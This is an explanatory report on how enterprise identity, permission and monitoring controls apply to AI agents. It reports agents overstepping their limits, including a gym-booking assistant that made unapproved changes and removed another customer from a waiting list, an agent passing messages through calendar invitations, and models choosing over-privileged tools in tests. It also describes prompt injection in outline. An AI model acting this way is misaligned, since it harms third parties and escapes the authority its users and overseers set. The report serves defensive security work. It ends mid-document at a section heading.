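# Enterprise security controls and AI agents: which still work and which break

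## How company security controls work, and how an agent differs from an employee

An enterprise security control is any technical or organisational measure a company uses to prevent or detect misuse of its systems. Most controls in daily use were developed for employees, who log in to an account, open files and send messages. Companies now give the same kind of access to AI agents, which are software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools to pursue a goal someone gave it. An agent can read the same mailbox and call the same payment system as the clerk it helps. A control that restrains the clerk may not restrain the agent, and whether it does varies among the five most important controls.

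Identity and access management (IAM) covers the systems that create accounts, check who is acting and control what each principal may do. A principal is any person or program that a system can identify and grant permissions to. IAM keeps people, including former employees, away from data and functions outside their work. It depends on each employee being one person with one job. The personnel department knows who manages that person and when they start and leave, so the company can open and close the account on those dates.

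Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two independent kinds of proof at login, such as a password and a registered phone. Companies adopted it to protect against stolen and guessed passwords. A thief abroad may have the password but rarely has the employee's phone, so the control depends on a person who is in one place and keeps a device close.

A thief who gets past an employee's login appears to the system as that employee. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) is designed to detect this, as well as employees who turn against the company. It learns what is normal for each account or device and raises an alert when activity departs from it, for example when someone who opens twenty files a day opens a thousand at three in the morning. UEBA relies on regular habits, which people have because they sleep, keep working hours and read at a limited speed.

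Data loss prevention (DLP) tools recognise sensitive data, such as card numbers or files marked confidential, and block or record attempts to send it where it should not go. They guard against accidental leaks as well as theft. They can also show a warning, which, unlike a block, depends on how the employee responds. An employee who reads that an attachment contains customer records may hesitate, and knows that the employer can punish anyone who ignores the warning.

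Awareness training teaches staff to recognise phishing (messages that trick the reader into giving up a password or opening a harmful file) and to report it. It depends on employees being able to learn the lesson, remember it months later and care about the consequences of ignoring it. In TechRadar's *Your security team doesn’t know about half its users*, the chief executive of Menlo Security, which sells browser security, describes the users that all these controls assume as "people who pause before clicking".

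### An employee, a program and an agent

An agent works in a loop. The language model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, and proposes an action, such as searching a mailbox. Software called the harness carries out the search and returns the result to the model, which proposes the next action. In a filing to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) noted that "agent" has no settled definition yet, but took the common element to be this capacity to decide on actions and then perform them.

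Conventional software also acts without a person at every step, but an agent differs from it first in how it gets its orders. With conventional software, a click or a completed form clearly records what the user wanted. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, that an agent may instead get a scanned invoice and a spoken instruction. The agent then has to work out from them how far its authority goes.

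OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs, compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent each handle an invoice. The employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd and decides whether to pay or ask. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing. Suppose the agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoices need signatures, so the agent tries to renew it. The vendor may be approved, the amount may be within the limit, and every component involved may allow the payment. But renewing the subscription means signing a contract with legal consequences, a task nobody assigned to the agent.

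In OpenAI's comparison, the employee recognises the new commitment and escalates. Real employees sometimes renew things they should not, which is one reason companies have spending limits and second signatures. An agent might also stop and ask, but the company has less assurance that it will. Fixed software cannot enter a contract that its rules do not cover, and most employees know roughly where their job ends and that they will answer for overstepping it. An agent can improvise as an employee can, but it has no career to lose if it oversteps.

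A case similar to the invoice story has happened outside the office. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-security agency, drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant and a gym-booking system. The assistant made unapproved changes so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo.

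Anthropic describes a subtler variant in which an agent without access to email finds that it can pass on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, which it has permission to do. A control that looks for intruders or broken software would not detect this, because no attacker is involved and nothing has malfunctioned.

### Three ways an agent gets access

An agent can use a person's logged-in session. After a login, a website stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, which sends it with each later request in place of the password. An agent that operates the browser gets the access the cookie provides. OpenAI's Atlas browser, which the company scheduled to stop working in August 2026, had a mode in which the agent used sites where the person was already signed in. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* also described a logged-out mode,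 without the existing cookies, as a way to reduce the damage an attacker could do.

ChatGPT Work, another OpenAI product, runs the session in a cloud browser instead of on the employee's machine. The agent pauses while the employee signs in. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the model does not see the password, but the browser keeps the cookies for later visits. Notebookcheck points out that such a cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor, and that the cloud browser keeps running after the employee shuts the laptop.

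The second route is a delegated token. An access token is a digital credential, issued after login or consent, that lets its holder call a service until it expires or someone revokes it. OAuth, the standard by which a user or company lets one application act on another with limited permissions, produces such tokens. An employee might let the agent read the calendar but not send mail. In Microsoft's scheme for interactive agents, the token identifies the user as its subject and the agent as the actor, and the agent can access only that user's data. This is delegation in the proper sense, because the agent has authority to act for the user and both remain visible. South warns that, in practice, services often still cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the user's.

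Finally, an agent can have its own identity, called a non-human identity, the general term for accounts and credentials that belong to software. This suits agents that run with no user present, such as one that monitors network logs overnight. An administrator has to consent to the agent's permissions, which in Microsoft's scheme can cover the company's whole environment. Microsoft advises against giving such an agent an ordinary employee account, because sign-in policies written for people don't apply correctly to it and the detection of risky logins gets worse. An agent may also switch between routes, for example by working on its own for an hour and then acting for a user.

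How well a security control works depends largely on how the agent gets access. Suppose an agent pays the wrong supplier. If it borrowed an employee's session, the payment log shows only the employee. If it used a delegated token, the log can show both the employee and the agent. If it has its own identity, the log shows only the agent, and someone has to look up who is responsible for it. The access route also affects what happens when a system requires a second login factor. With a borrowed session, the employee has already provided it. With a delegated token, the employee provides it when granting consent. When the agent has its own identity, the employee may be unavailable to provide it.

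### Too much permission, and instructions from strangers

Least privilege is the rule that a principal gets only the permissions its task needs. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, illustrates a breach of this rule with a calendar bot. To arrange meetings for one manager, the bot needs access only to that manager's calendar. If it can read every calendar in the company, anyone who can manipulate the bot can read them too.

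The rule depends on someone being able to list in advance what the task needs. This is hard for an agent that picks its own steps, and Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) pose it to industry as an open question in a NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The invoice agent, for example, cannot do its job without permission to pay, and the unwanted renewal uses that same permission. Tokens that cover a single task reduce this problem if someone can describe the task closely enough.

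Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker. For example, an attacker might send a message telling an agent that monitors a mailbox to download a file containing malware, and the agent downloads it without any employee clicking on anything. The attack works because the model receives the user's instructions and the material it processes as the same kind of input. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it.

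A successful prompt injection makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but it makes an agent take a bad action with whatever permissions the agent holds. Least privilege doesn't prevent injections from succeeding, but it restricts what the attacker gains, as do limits enforced at the system the action would affect.

### Testing a control, and what people expect the result to be

Whether a security control still works for an AI agent depends on whether its assumptions about the actor hold for an agent with the access in question. Controls that never needed a human work unchanged. For example, a network rule that blocks an outside address blocks it for every sender. Other controls still serve a purpose but need adapting, because the company must supply something that employment used to supply, such as a manager responsible for an account. A control no longer works if it relies on a trait that the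 agent lacks and nothing can replace. For example, a fingerprint reader cannot verify a program. The same control can fall into different categories depending on whether the agent uses a borrowed session or has its own identity.

Some people expect most of the old controls to fail. The chief executive of Menlo Security says agents break the assumptions behind authentication, behaviour analytics and DLP, because they don't hesitate before opening a file or notice a suspicious prompt. According to a VentureBeat article sponsored by 1Password, which makes password managers, traditional identity systems cannot deal with the intent behind an agent.

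Others think the familiar principles only need re-applying. TechRadar's *Agentic security doesn't need a whole new definition*, by the journalist Craig Hale, lists least privilege, strong authentication and separation of duties (no one person may both start and approve a sensitive transaction) as fundamentals that still apply. Victoria Pillitteri of NIST told a workshop that AI systems are in many ways "just smart software". OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries* treats her remark as typical of years of official thinking.

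NIST asked for comments on agent security in early 2026 and received more than 80 substantive replies. According to the Technology Policy Institute's count in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the most common position was to extend existing frameworks rather than build new ones. But the commenters also treated agents as different in kind from both ordinary software and chatbots. In NIST's own account of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that the threats are new and that established principles still apply but need adapting.

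These views are more compatible than the headlines suggest, because one side is mostly discussing principles and the other mechanisms. The principle of least privilege does not depend on the user being human, but mechanisms such as behaviour baselines are built from patterns in how people act. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write in the same document that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, and that companies should still manage agent security within their existing frameworks.

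There is still disagreement about agents that do harm with valid permissions and no attacker behind them. NIST's definition of a security incident depends on whether an event happens "without lawful authority", and Anthropic argues that an agent using access the user granted arguably has that authority. If Anthropic is right, re-applying the old principles will miss this kind of failure because they have no category for it.

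### How far to trust the evidence

Most surveys on the subject come from vendors selling a solution. The Menlo Security article reports that 22% of security teams manage agents as independent identities, but it doesn't describe the survey behind that figure. It then recommends placing security in the browser, where Menlo's products work. Vendors also promote the opposite view. Okta sells identity management, and its *Securing the agentic enterprise starts with identity* (2026) reports a panel's message that "The principles aren't new, but the pace is". These commercial interests affect who is surveyed and what they are asked, though they don't make the figures false. Vendors' claims about how their own products behave are more reliable, because customers can check them.

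Red-team results show what can happen when specialists attack a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. For example, two sets of commenters in the NIST consultation cited adaptive attacks that got past defences against injection and similar manipulation more than 90% of the time, according to the Technology Policy Institute. That is the success rate of a determined attacker who adjusts to the defence, and it doesn't measure how many company agents face such an attacker in a given month. Anthropic stated in March 2026 that its list of threats came from research and red-teaming, not observed incidents, and that most attackers still earned more from phishing and ransomware.

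Incident reports describe real events, but they are few, and only some incidents become public. The gym case surfaced because it was strange and a customer lost a place. If an agent renews a subscription without anyone noticing, the incident may never appear in the news or even on the company's own incident list. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's invented scenarios, an attacker steers a procurement agent into approving payments, and the audit log looks legitimate because a trusted agent made every entry. A short list of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely cause harm.

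## Identity management: accounts, owners and account lifecycles

An employee's account usually begins with an entry in the personnel system. When a company hires an accounts clerk, for example, the personnel department records the clerk's name, job title, manager and start date. The identity provider, the central service that holds accounts and checks logins, receives this entry and opens an account. The clerk also needs accounts in the invoice system, the expenses application and a few dozen other services, many of which belong to outside firms.

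Companies automate this with a standard called System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM). It defines a common format for user and group records, and a set of web requests for creating, changing and deleting them. On the clerk's first day, the identity provider sends each application a request to create an account. If the clerk moves to the treasury team, the personnel department changes the job title and the identity provider sends an update that moves the clerk from one group to another. On the clerk's last day, it sends a request to disable or delete the account. SCIM only keeps the accounts in line with the personnel record. Booth and colleagues note in their NIST concept paper that it does not check passwords or decide who may open a file.

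Every step in an employee account's lifecycle depends on a fact about employment. The account opens because someone interviewed a real person and signed a contract. Access changes because a manager knows what the new job requires. The account closes because there is a leaving date, which the payroll office has its own reasons to get right. Even for people, the process is far from perfect. Contractors are often missing from the personnel system, and old permissions build up as staff change roles. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* lists that build-up among the problems identity specialists have still not solved.

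### The same steps when the actor is an agent

An agent can start work without any entry in the personnel system. In VentureBeat's *AI agents need more than access control* (2026), an article sponsored by Cisco, the company's identity product chief Matt Caulfield says, "We hire people over weeks or months. We hire agents in minutes." A marketing team, for example, can build an agent in a hosted tool in an afternoon, and nobody runs a background check. South describes a more extreme case in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. To make connections easy, its designers let any client register itself with a server and collect credentials. The server then held a list of clients that weren't linked to any developer or company.

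*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that one person normally has one account, but the same agent configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. If fifty copies share an account and one misbehaves, the company cannot suspend the account without stopping the other forty-nine. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, discussed this at its San Francisco meeting. Existing identifiers have often blurred the difference between a piece of software and one running instance of it. That difference is harder to ignore when an agent creates a subagent for part of a task.

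The next stage in an employee's lifecycle is a change of job. An agent's job can change when a developer connects another tool or updates the model, but nobody notifies HR. The agent keeps the same permissions even though it may now behave differently. An attacker can exploit this. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a scenario in which someone replaces the approved model and the agent keeps working under its old credentials.

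An agent that reconciles one month's invoices may run for only an hour, and the personnel system will never send a leaving date to trigger the closure of its account. According to NIST, short-lived agents are common, but not every company realises that these agents' credentials should be equally short-lived. Many developers use an API key, a long-lived secret that lets whoever holds it call a service. The key may stay in a configuration file long after the agent has finished, and anyone who finds it can still use it.

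When an agent's creator leaves the company, the personnel system closes the creator's account. If the agent uses that account, it stops, possibly in the middle of a month-end process that nobody knew depended on it. If the agent has a separate account, it keeps running, with nobody left to review its permissions. South recommends that companies plan for transferring ownership and avoid tying an agent's management to a single user.

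An unregistered agent never enters the account lifecycle process. A developer may install one on a laptop and let it work under the developer's own account, in which case the identity provider records only another login by a known employee. NIST acknowledges that many developers prefer this arrangement, but the arrangement makes a central register of agents hard to maintain.

The personnel record therefore no longer works as the trigger for opening and closing agents' accounts. SCIM can be adapted, because its requests could carry an agent's record as easily as a clerk's. *SCIM Agents and Agentic Applications Extension* (Abbey and Cohen, 2025) proposed a format whose fields, as listed in Security Boulevard's *SCIM for AI* (2025), include an agent's name, its type, its owners and the applications it belongs to. That proposal expired in April 2026, and two months later *AI Agent Resource Extension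 for the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM)* (Kazzouzi, 2026) proposed another. Every owner entry in this IETF draft must contain the identifier of the owner's SCIM record. A company could use that link to find every agent whose owner has left and freeze those agents until someone else takes them on.

An IETF draft is a proposal that anyone may submit, so applications may never support this one. South argues that revoking an agent's current credential is not enough when a company retires the agent or suspects a compromise. The delete request has to remove the agent's identity from every connected system, or the agent may obtain a new credential.

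### Service accounts and workload identity

Companies have managed accounts for software for decades. The oldest method is the service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. A nightly backup program, for example, logs in with a service account, copies the same files to the same place and logs out. Administrators often give such an account broad permissions and a password that rarely changes. They tolerate the risk because the program does only what its code specifies.

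Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, describes a hypothetical team that hurriedly gives a procurement agent a service account. The agent reads purchase requests and raises orders. After two weeks, auditors find orders outside company policy, contracts renewed at outdated prices and changes to suppliers' bank details. The account had permission for all of these actions because it was meant for software with a fixed routine. It also had no named sponsor, so nobody was responsible for noticing the problems. These mistakes are ordinary, and they might never have caused harm if a conventional program had used the account.

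Workload identity is a newer method of proving which running program, or workload, is making a request without storing a password anywhere, such as in a configuration file. The best-known standard is the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE). Companies that use it run a service that issues identities, usually its companion software, SPIRE. When a program starts and asks for an identity, SPIRE checks properties of the process, such as the machine and cloud account it runs on. If they match what an administrator registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate that renews automatically. Two programs can then show each other their certificates before exchanging data. A thief who copies a certificate has little time to use it before it expires.

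This works unchanged for an agent that runs on the company's own servers, because SPIRE identifies a program the same way whether or not it contains a language model. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and related work as the most mature part of agent identity, but they note that it authenticates "the container and not the content" (a container is a packaged program that runs in isolation). The invoice agent presents an equally valid certificate whether it is paying a genuine supplier or following an instruction that an attacker hid in an invoice. The certificate also does not show whether the finance director or a trainee asked for the payment. Flanagan writes that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

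SPIFFE also requires control of the infrastructure. SPIRE can check a process on the company's own machines, but a supplier that receives a request from the agent cannot see those machines. South considers this a serious obstacle for agents that work across several organisations. The same problem arises when a company rents an agent that runs in a vendor's cloud.

### What a company should record about an agent

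An agent needs a record that serves as both a personnel file and a certificate. The Coalition for Secure AI proposes including information such as the agent's code, model version, tools, operating environment and current task, and the principal it acts for. Bradshaw adds a named sponsor and a bounded mandate. The invoice agent's record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Example | When it changes |
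|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable, with a named deputy | When either person moves or leaves |
| Purpose | Match invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments | When the company gives the agent other work |
| Software components | Code version, model version, instructions, list of tools | At every update |
| Runtime | Cloud account, container and current certificate | At every start |
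| Task | The March invoices, at the request of a particular clerk | With every assignment |

Booth and colleagues asked industry whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or should change with the task. The table suggests that a company needs both kinds. The Coalition for Secure AI likewise recommends a persistent identity for the agent and a separate one for each running instance. The persistent identity lets a manager review the agent every quarter, and the separate identities let an administrator stop one instance out of fifty.

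For agents with dangerous permissions, the coalition wants the software components checked as well as listed. The developer signs a manifest with the code's version and its hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file. If the software that loads does not match, the system blocks high-impact actions and starts to revoke the agent's access. This would catch the swapped model described earlier but not prompt injection, because a hidden instruction changes what the agent does without changing its code. Many companies rent their model from a provider and never hold the file to check, so they have to rely on the provider's version label.

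Not everyone who deals with the agent should see the whole record. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and leaves time for a job interview their employer must not hear about. If the airline received the full task, it would learn far more than it needs to sell a ticket. A service can often confirm that an agent has authority for an action without learning who granted it. The company can keep the full record internally and send each service only the part it has to check.

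The coalition recommends registering every agent with the full five-part record, even those that do little, and varying the strength of the other controls. A simple question-answering agent could use a narrow service account with basic logging, while one that moves money would need short-lived credentials, continuous checks and human approval. Registering them all seems right, because a company cannot judge whether an agent is harmless unless it knows the agent exists.

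### NIST's demonstration project

The most closely watched attempt to turn these ideas into working systems belongs to the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example solutions with commercial products. Its concept paper of February 2026, by Booth and colleagues, proposed to test existing identity standards on agents before anyone invents new ones. The project would cover five areas:

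- telling agents apart from human users
- granting and enforcing an agent's permissions
- linking an agent to the user it acts for
- logging what agents do
- tracking where the data and instructions given to an agent came from.

The candidate standards included SCIM for managing accounts, SPIFFE for authenticating programs and OAuth for permissions. Booth and colleagues suggested trying them on agents that help office staff, agents that analyse security data and agents that write and deploy software. The final product would be a practice guide describing systems that the centre had built in its laboratories.

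The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk by one of the paper's co-authors. This consultation was separate from NIST's request for comments on agent security. The number of responses shows wide interest but not agreement.

In NIST's August blog post, which drew on the comments, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warned that early users of agents were repeating old mistakes, such as sharing passwords and relying on keys that never expire. They want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it, and they report that companies and identity vendors agree on this. In September NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens, a subject included in the concept paper's plans. Booth and three colleagues published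 the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on 27 October.

The practice guide is further off. In November 2026 the page for NCCoE's project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) The centre has published a summary of the responses on an online hub and now accepts feedback with no deadline. Companies deploying agents today have NIST's advice on principles, but no NIST-tested design to copy.

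### Products, and how many agents companies know about

Vendors have moved faster. By October 2025 South had already named Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and an Okta product among systems that discover, approve and audit agents through procedures similar to those for human users. South warned that these systems were largely proprietary and did not work well together. A company with agents in two vendors' systems could end up with two separate registers of agents.

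The Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization*, a product directory, listed 16 tools on 17 November 2026, including Okta's Auth0 for AI Agents. Two of the entries address gaps described above. Since October, Aembit has offered to give an employee's personal agent its own identity, tied to the employee, which the company can revoke while the employee continues to work. BeyondTrust sells a module that searches computers for agents and MCP servers, including unregistered ones. The directory checks its entries against public sources such as vendors' websites, and its laboratory tests of both products are still pending. It is therefore good evidence that these features are on sale, but not of how many agents a search misses. An agent that a team built inside a hosted service, for example, might leave nothing on the computers that BeyondTrust's module searches.

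Figures on how companies manage their agents are easier to find than figures on whether they can list them. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The first number may well be the source of the 22% in the Menlo Security article. Otsuka and colleagues took both figures from an earlier publication and give no sample, date or sponsor, so the figures deserve little weight. They also don't show whether companies can list all their agents, since a company may give separate identities to the ten agents it knows about and have forty others on employees' laptops.

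Otsuka and colleagues also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, which found 144 for every human identity. That figure includes ordinary service accounts and API keys, so it is not a count of agents. It suggests that many companies already had a large number of software credentials to track before agents added more.

Surveys of agent inventories are all limited by the fact that security teams can report only the agents they know about. A company may answer confidently because it has good records or because it has never looked for unrecorded agents. Comparing its register with a search of its computers, cloud accounts and hosted services would be more reliable. Large organisations are not obviously ahead of smaller ones. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the federal government had no unified system across its agencies for establishing an agent's identity,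 according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

### Employees, workloads or a third kind of principal

The Security Boulevard article takes the 2025 SCIM proposal to mean that agents should have owners, permissions and lifecycle events "just like human users". This is attractive because companies already know how to approve, review and close accounts. But the comparison with employees can mislead. A clerk is one person who can be questioned, retrained or dismissed, and a company that calls its agent a digital worker may forget that someone else has to answer for what the agent does.

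South expects most companies to treat agents as workloads in the near term, using what the OpenID paper calls an enhanced service account. The agent gets a software identity, and its token also includes the model, provider and version. This approach requires the fewest new systems. It suits an agent with a narrow, repeated job but is less suitable for one that serves several people in a day, because the extra details describe the software, not the person it is working for.

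Otsuka and colleagues reject both approaches. They compare humans and agents by what each is made of, whether it persists, whether anyone can verify it and whether it has legal standing. An agent's components can all change, its working memory often resets, the same input can produce different outputs, and it cannot be held liable. They conclude that identity systems for agents must be designed from first principles.

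The differences are real, but the conclusion is too strong for agents inside one company. A backup program has no body or legal standing either, and companies cope by making a person responsible for it. Unpredictable behaviour is a better argument, but companies have always needed permissions and monitoring for that, because they can't use identity management to predict what a clerk will do with a valid account either. The Coalition for Secure AI takes the more practical position that agents are distinct from both users and service accounts, but can be managed by extending the identity systems companies already own. The agent would become a third kind of entry in an existing directory, with an owner, as an employee has a manager, and a certificate like any other workload.

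The case for something new is stronger when agents deal with other companies. A supplier may receive an order from a subagent started by a buyer's agent, but have no way to consult the buyer's directory. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying such a chain. The coalition suggests short-lived credentials that the supplier can check with each request, and tight limits on unknown agents, such as read-only access. NIST's project will not resolve this soon, because Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of its first phase.

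## Permissions and acting on someone's behalf

Companies usually assign permissions by role rather than to each employee individually, a practice called role-based access control. They define roles, such as accounts clerk or treasury analyst, attach permissions to each role and give employees the roles that match their jobs. A new accounts clerk immediately gets access to the invoice system, the supplier database and the finance team's shared folders, including some the clerk may never need.

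A role grants all the access a job might require over a year. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, calls this a compromise, which companies accepted because they had no practical way to set an employee's access task by task. Access reviews, often yearly, are meant to remove the excess. Each manager gets a list of the team's permissions and confirms or withdraws each one. A manager who doesn't recognise a permission has little reason to withdraw it, since withdrawing it by mistake would stop somebody's work. The lists are also long. The chief executive of Teleport (2026), which sells identity products, says most organisations have more groups and roles than employees.

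Over-broad roles have been tolerable only because people do not open most of the files they can access, which limits the harm. A clerk with access to ten thousand files opens the few needed for the current invoice. No access rule stops the clerk from opening the rest, but looking through them would take weeks, and an employee found reading a colleague's disciplinary file would have to explain it.

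An agent may use any access it has, including permissions that have gone unused for years. If someone asks it what the company pays for cleaning, it can search every folder open to it and quote a confidential contract dispute because the text matched the question. A yearly access review is also too slow for an agent that exists for an hour, or that gains a new tool the week after the review. Roles still limit what an agent can access, but a company can no longer count on most of a role's permissions going unused.

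### How often agents use more power than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested this tendency on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools that could each complete it, but three had more authority than the task required. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the ordinary personnel system, with its checks and notifications, or write directly to the employee database. The researchers made the ordinary tools fail temporarily, and counted a violation when a model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones.

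Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was the worst at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The models chose powerful tools more often after ordinary ones failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, but in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. These models are older than the ones companies now deploy, and the gap between the best and the worst suggests that newer models may do better.

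Telling the model how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the tasks on eight models with a label on every tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10" (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*). The labels cut violations by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas irrelevant labels about response times did not reduce them. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the use of powerful tools until ordinary ones had failed.

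Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks that a model completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. In the rest, the model still used a powerful tool or didn't finish. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend using labels in addition to enforced limits, not in place of them.

### Excess permissions and security incidents

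The best-known figures linking excess permissions to harm come from interviews with 205 senior infrastructure and security leaders, which Eleven Market Research conducted for Teleport in December 2025. Of the organisations that gave AI systems more access than they needed, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to the task. In *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, Pitts (2026) concludes that least privilege can reduce incident rates by up to 4.5 times.

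The survey shows only that broad permissions and incidents occur together, not that the permissions cause the incidents. A company that has just had an incident is more likely to review its AI systems' permissions and judge them excessive. Companies that use AI heavily may also have both broader permissions and more incidents. In the same survey, 72% of companies that were confident in their AI deployments reported incidents, compared with 33% of the rest. Pitts suggests that confident companies have deployed more complex agents, and this could also explain part of the difference in incidents between companies with broad and narrow permissions.

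The definitions are also loose. The 59% of respondents who reported an incident include 24% who only suspected one. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*, "AI in infrastructure" covered compliance automation and incident detection as well as agents. If the two permission groups include every respondent, the overall rate implies that the careful group had only about 60 organisations, about ten of which reported an incident.

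Teleport sells products for limiting access, so it benefits from a large difference. The direction of the result is plausible, because an agent with fewer permissions can do less damage, but the figure of 4.5 deserves little weight. Another finding may be more useful: 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get, although most of them said only slightly more.

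### How OAuth passes authority to an application

A role sets what an employee may do. OAuth lets the employee pass some of that authority to an application. Suppose an employee wants a scheduling application to read a work calendar:

1. The application sends the employee's browser to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The employee logs in there, so the application never receives the password. A consent screen shows the requested permissions.
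3. The employee agrees, and the server sends the browser back to the application with a one-time code.
4. The application exchanges the code for an access token. It also presents a secret it created at the start, which proves that it is the application that began the process.
5. The application attaches the token to its requests. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request.

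Access tokens often last about an hour. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the application can use to get new access tokens without asking the employee again.

Otsuka and colleagues identify two assumptions in this design: that a person is present to consent when the application asks, and that authority passes only once, from one client to one service. Both assumptions hold for the scheduling application, and they hold reasonably well for an assistant that looks something up while the employee waits. South considers existing OAuth methods adequate for an agent that uses several tools inside one company with the user present.

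The assumption about consent fails when the agent keeps working after the person has left. South's example is an agent that spends several weeks preparing for a new employee's arrival by ordering equipment, creating accounts and arranging benefits. The access token from the first day soon expires. A refresh token lets the agent continue, but on consent that someone gave weeks earlier, before anyone knew which steps it would take. Circumstances may also have changed. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a message that waits in a queue while its recipient changes or someone withdraws approval to send it. The token can stay valid throughout. South recommends giving such an agent a lasting identity of its own and a way to ask the right person about exceptional steps, such as a signing bonus above the usual limit.

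Authority passes more than once when an agent divides its work among subagents. The main agent might ask one to search contracts and another to draft a letter. The simplest method is to give both the main agent's token, but this lets the letter-writing subagent search contracts too. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove, after three or four such hand-overs, which person had authorised the final action.

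Popular software for building agents does little to prevent this. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) examined three frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none restricts by default what a hijacked agent can do with its tools. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, did better because it ties each token to one server, but it doesn't reduce permissions when one agent delegates to another. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem. They acknowledge that none of the three frameworks claims to be an authorization system, so developers have to add the restrictions themselves.

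### Impersonation and delegation

According to Otsuka and colleagues, developers who apply OAuth to agents without changing it tend to choose between two poor options: a permanent API key with broad permissions, or impersonation, in which the agent replays the user's token and the service treats every request as the user's.

Impersonation makes it impossible to give the agent less authority than the person. Suppose a finance director may approve payments of up to €100,000, and the company wants the director's agent to prepare payments but never approve them. If the agent presents the director's token, the payment system has no basis for refusing an approval.

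A delegated token names the director in the field *sub* (subject) and the agent in the field *act* (actor). The payment system can then reject any approval made with a token that contains an actor. This works only if the payment system checks *act*. A service that checks only *sub* will treat the delegated token exactly like the director's own.

An agent gets a token to act for a user through token exchange. It sends the authorization server the user's token and its own credential. The server checks whether this agent may act for this user, then issues a new token for a particular service. Okta's *Securing the agentic enterprise* (2026) follows one request through an invented company. An employee types a question into a chat application, which passes it to an orchestrating agent. That agent passes it to a knowledge agent, which queries a database. Each hand-over to another agent or tool requires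 a new exchange. The final token names the employee as the subject, lists the knowledge agent, the orchestrating agent and the chat application as a chain of actors, and allows only reading from that database.

In Okta's design, an agent acting for a user has only the permissions that both of them hold. An employee who may not read salary data cannot get it through an agent that may, and the agent cannot use any of the employee's rights that it lacks itself. This adapts OAuth to agents without replacing it, but Okta writes that such a design works across vendors only if every party implements the standards in the same way. Part of the method also relies on a proposal that South still listed as an IETF draft in October 2025.

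### Narrowing authority at each hand-over

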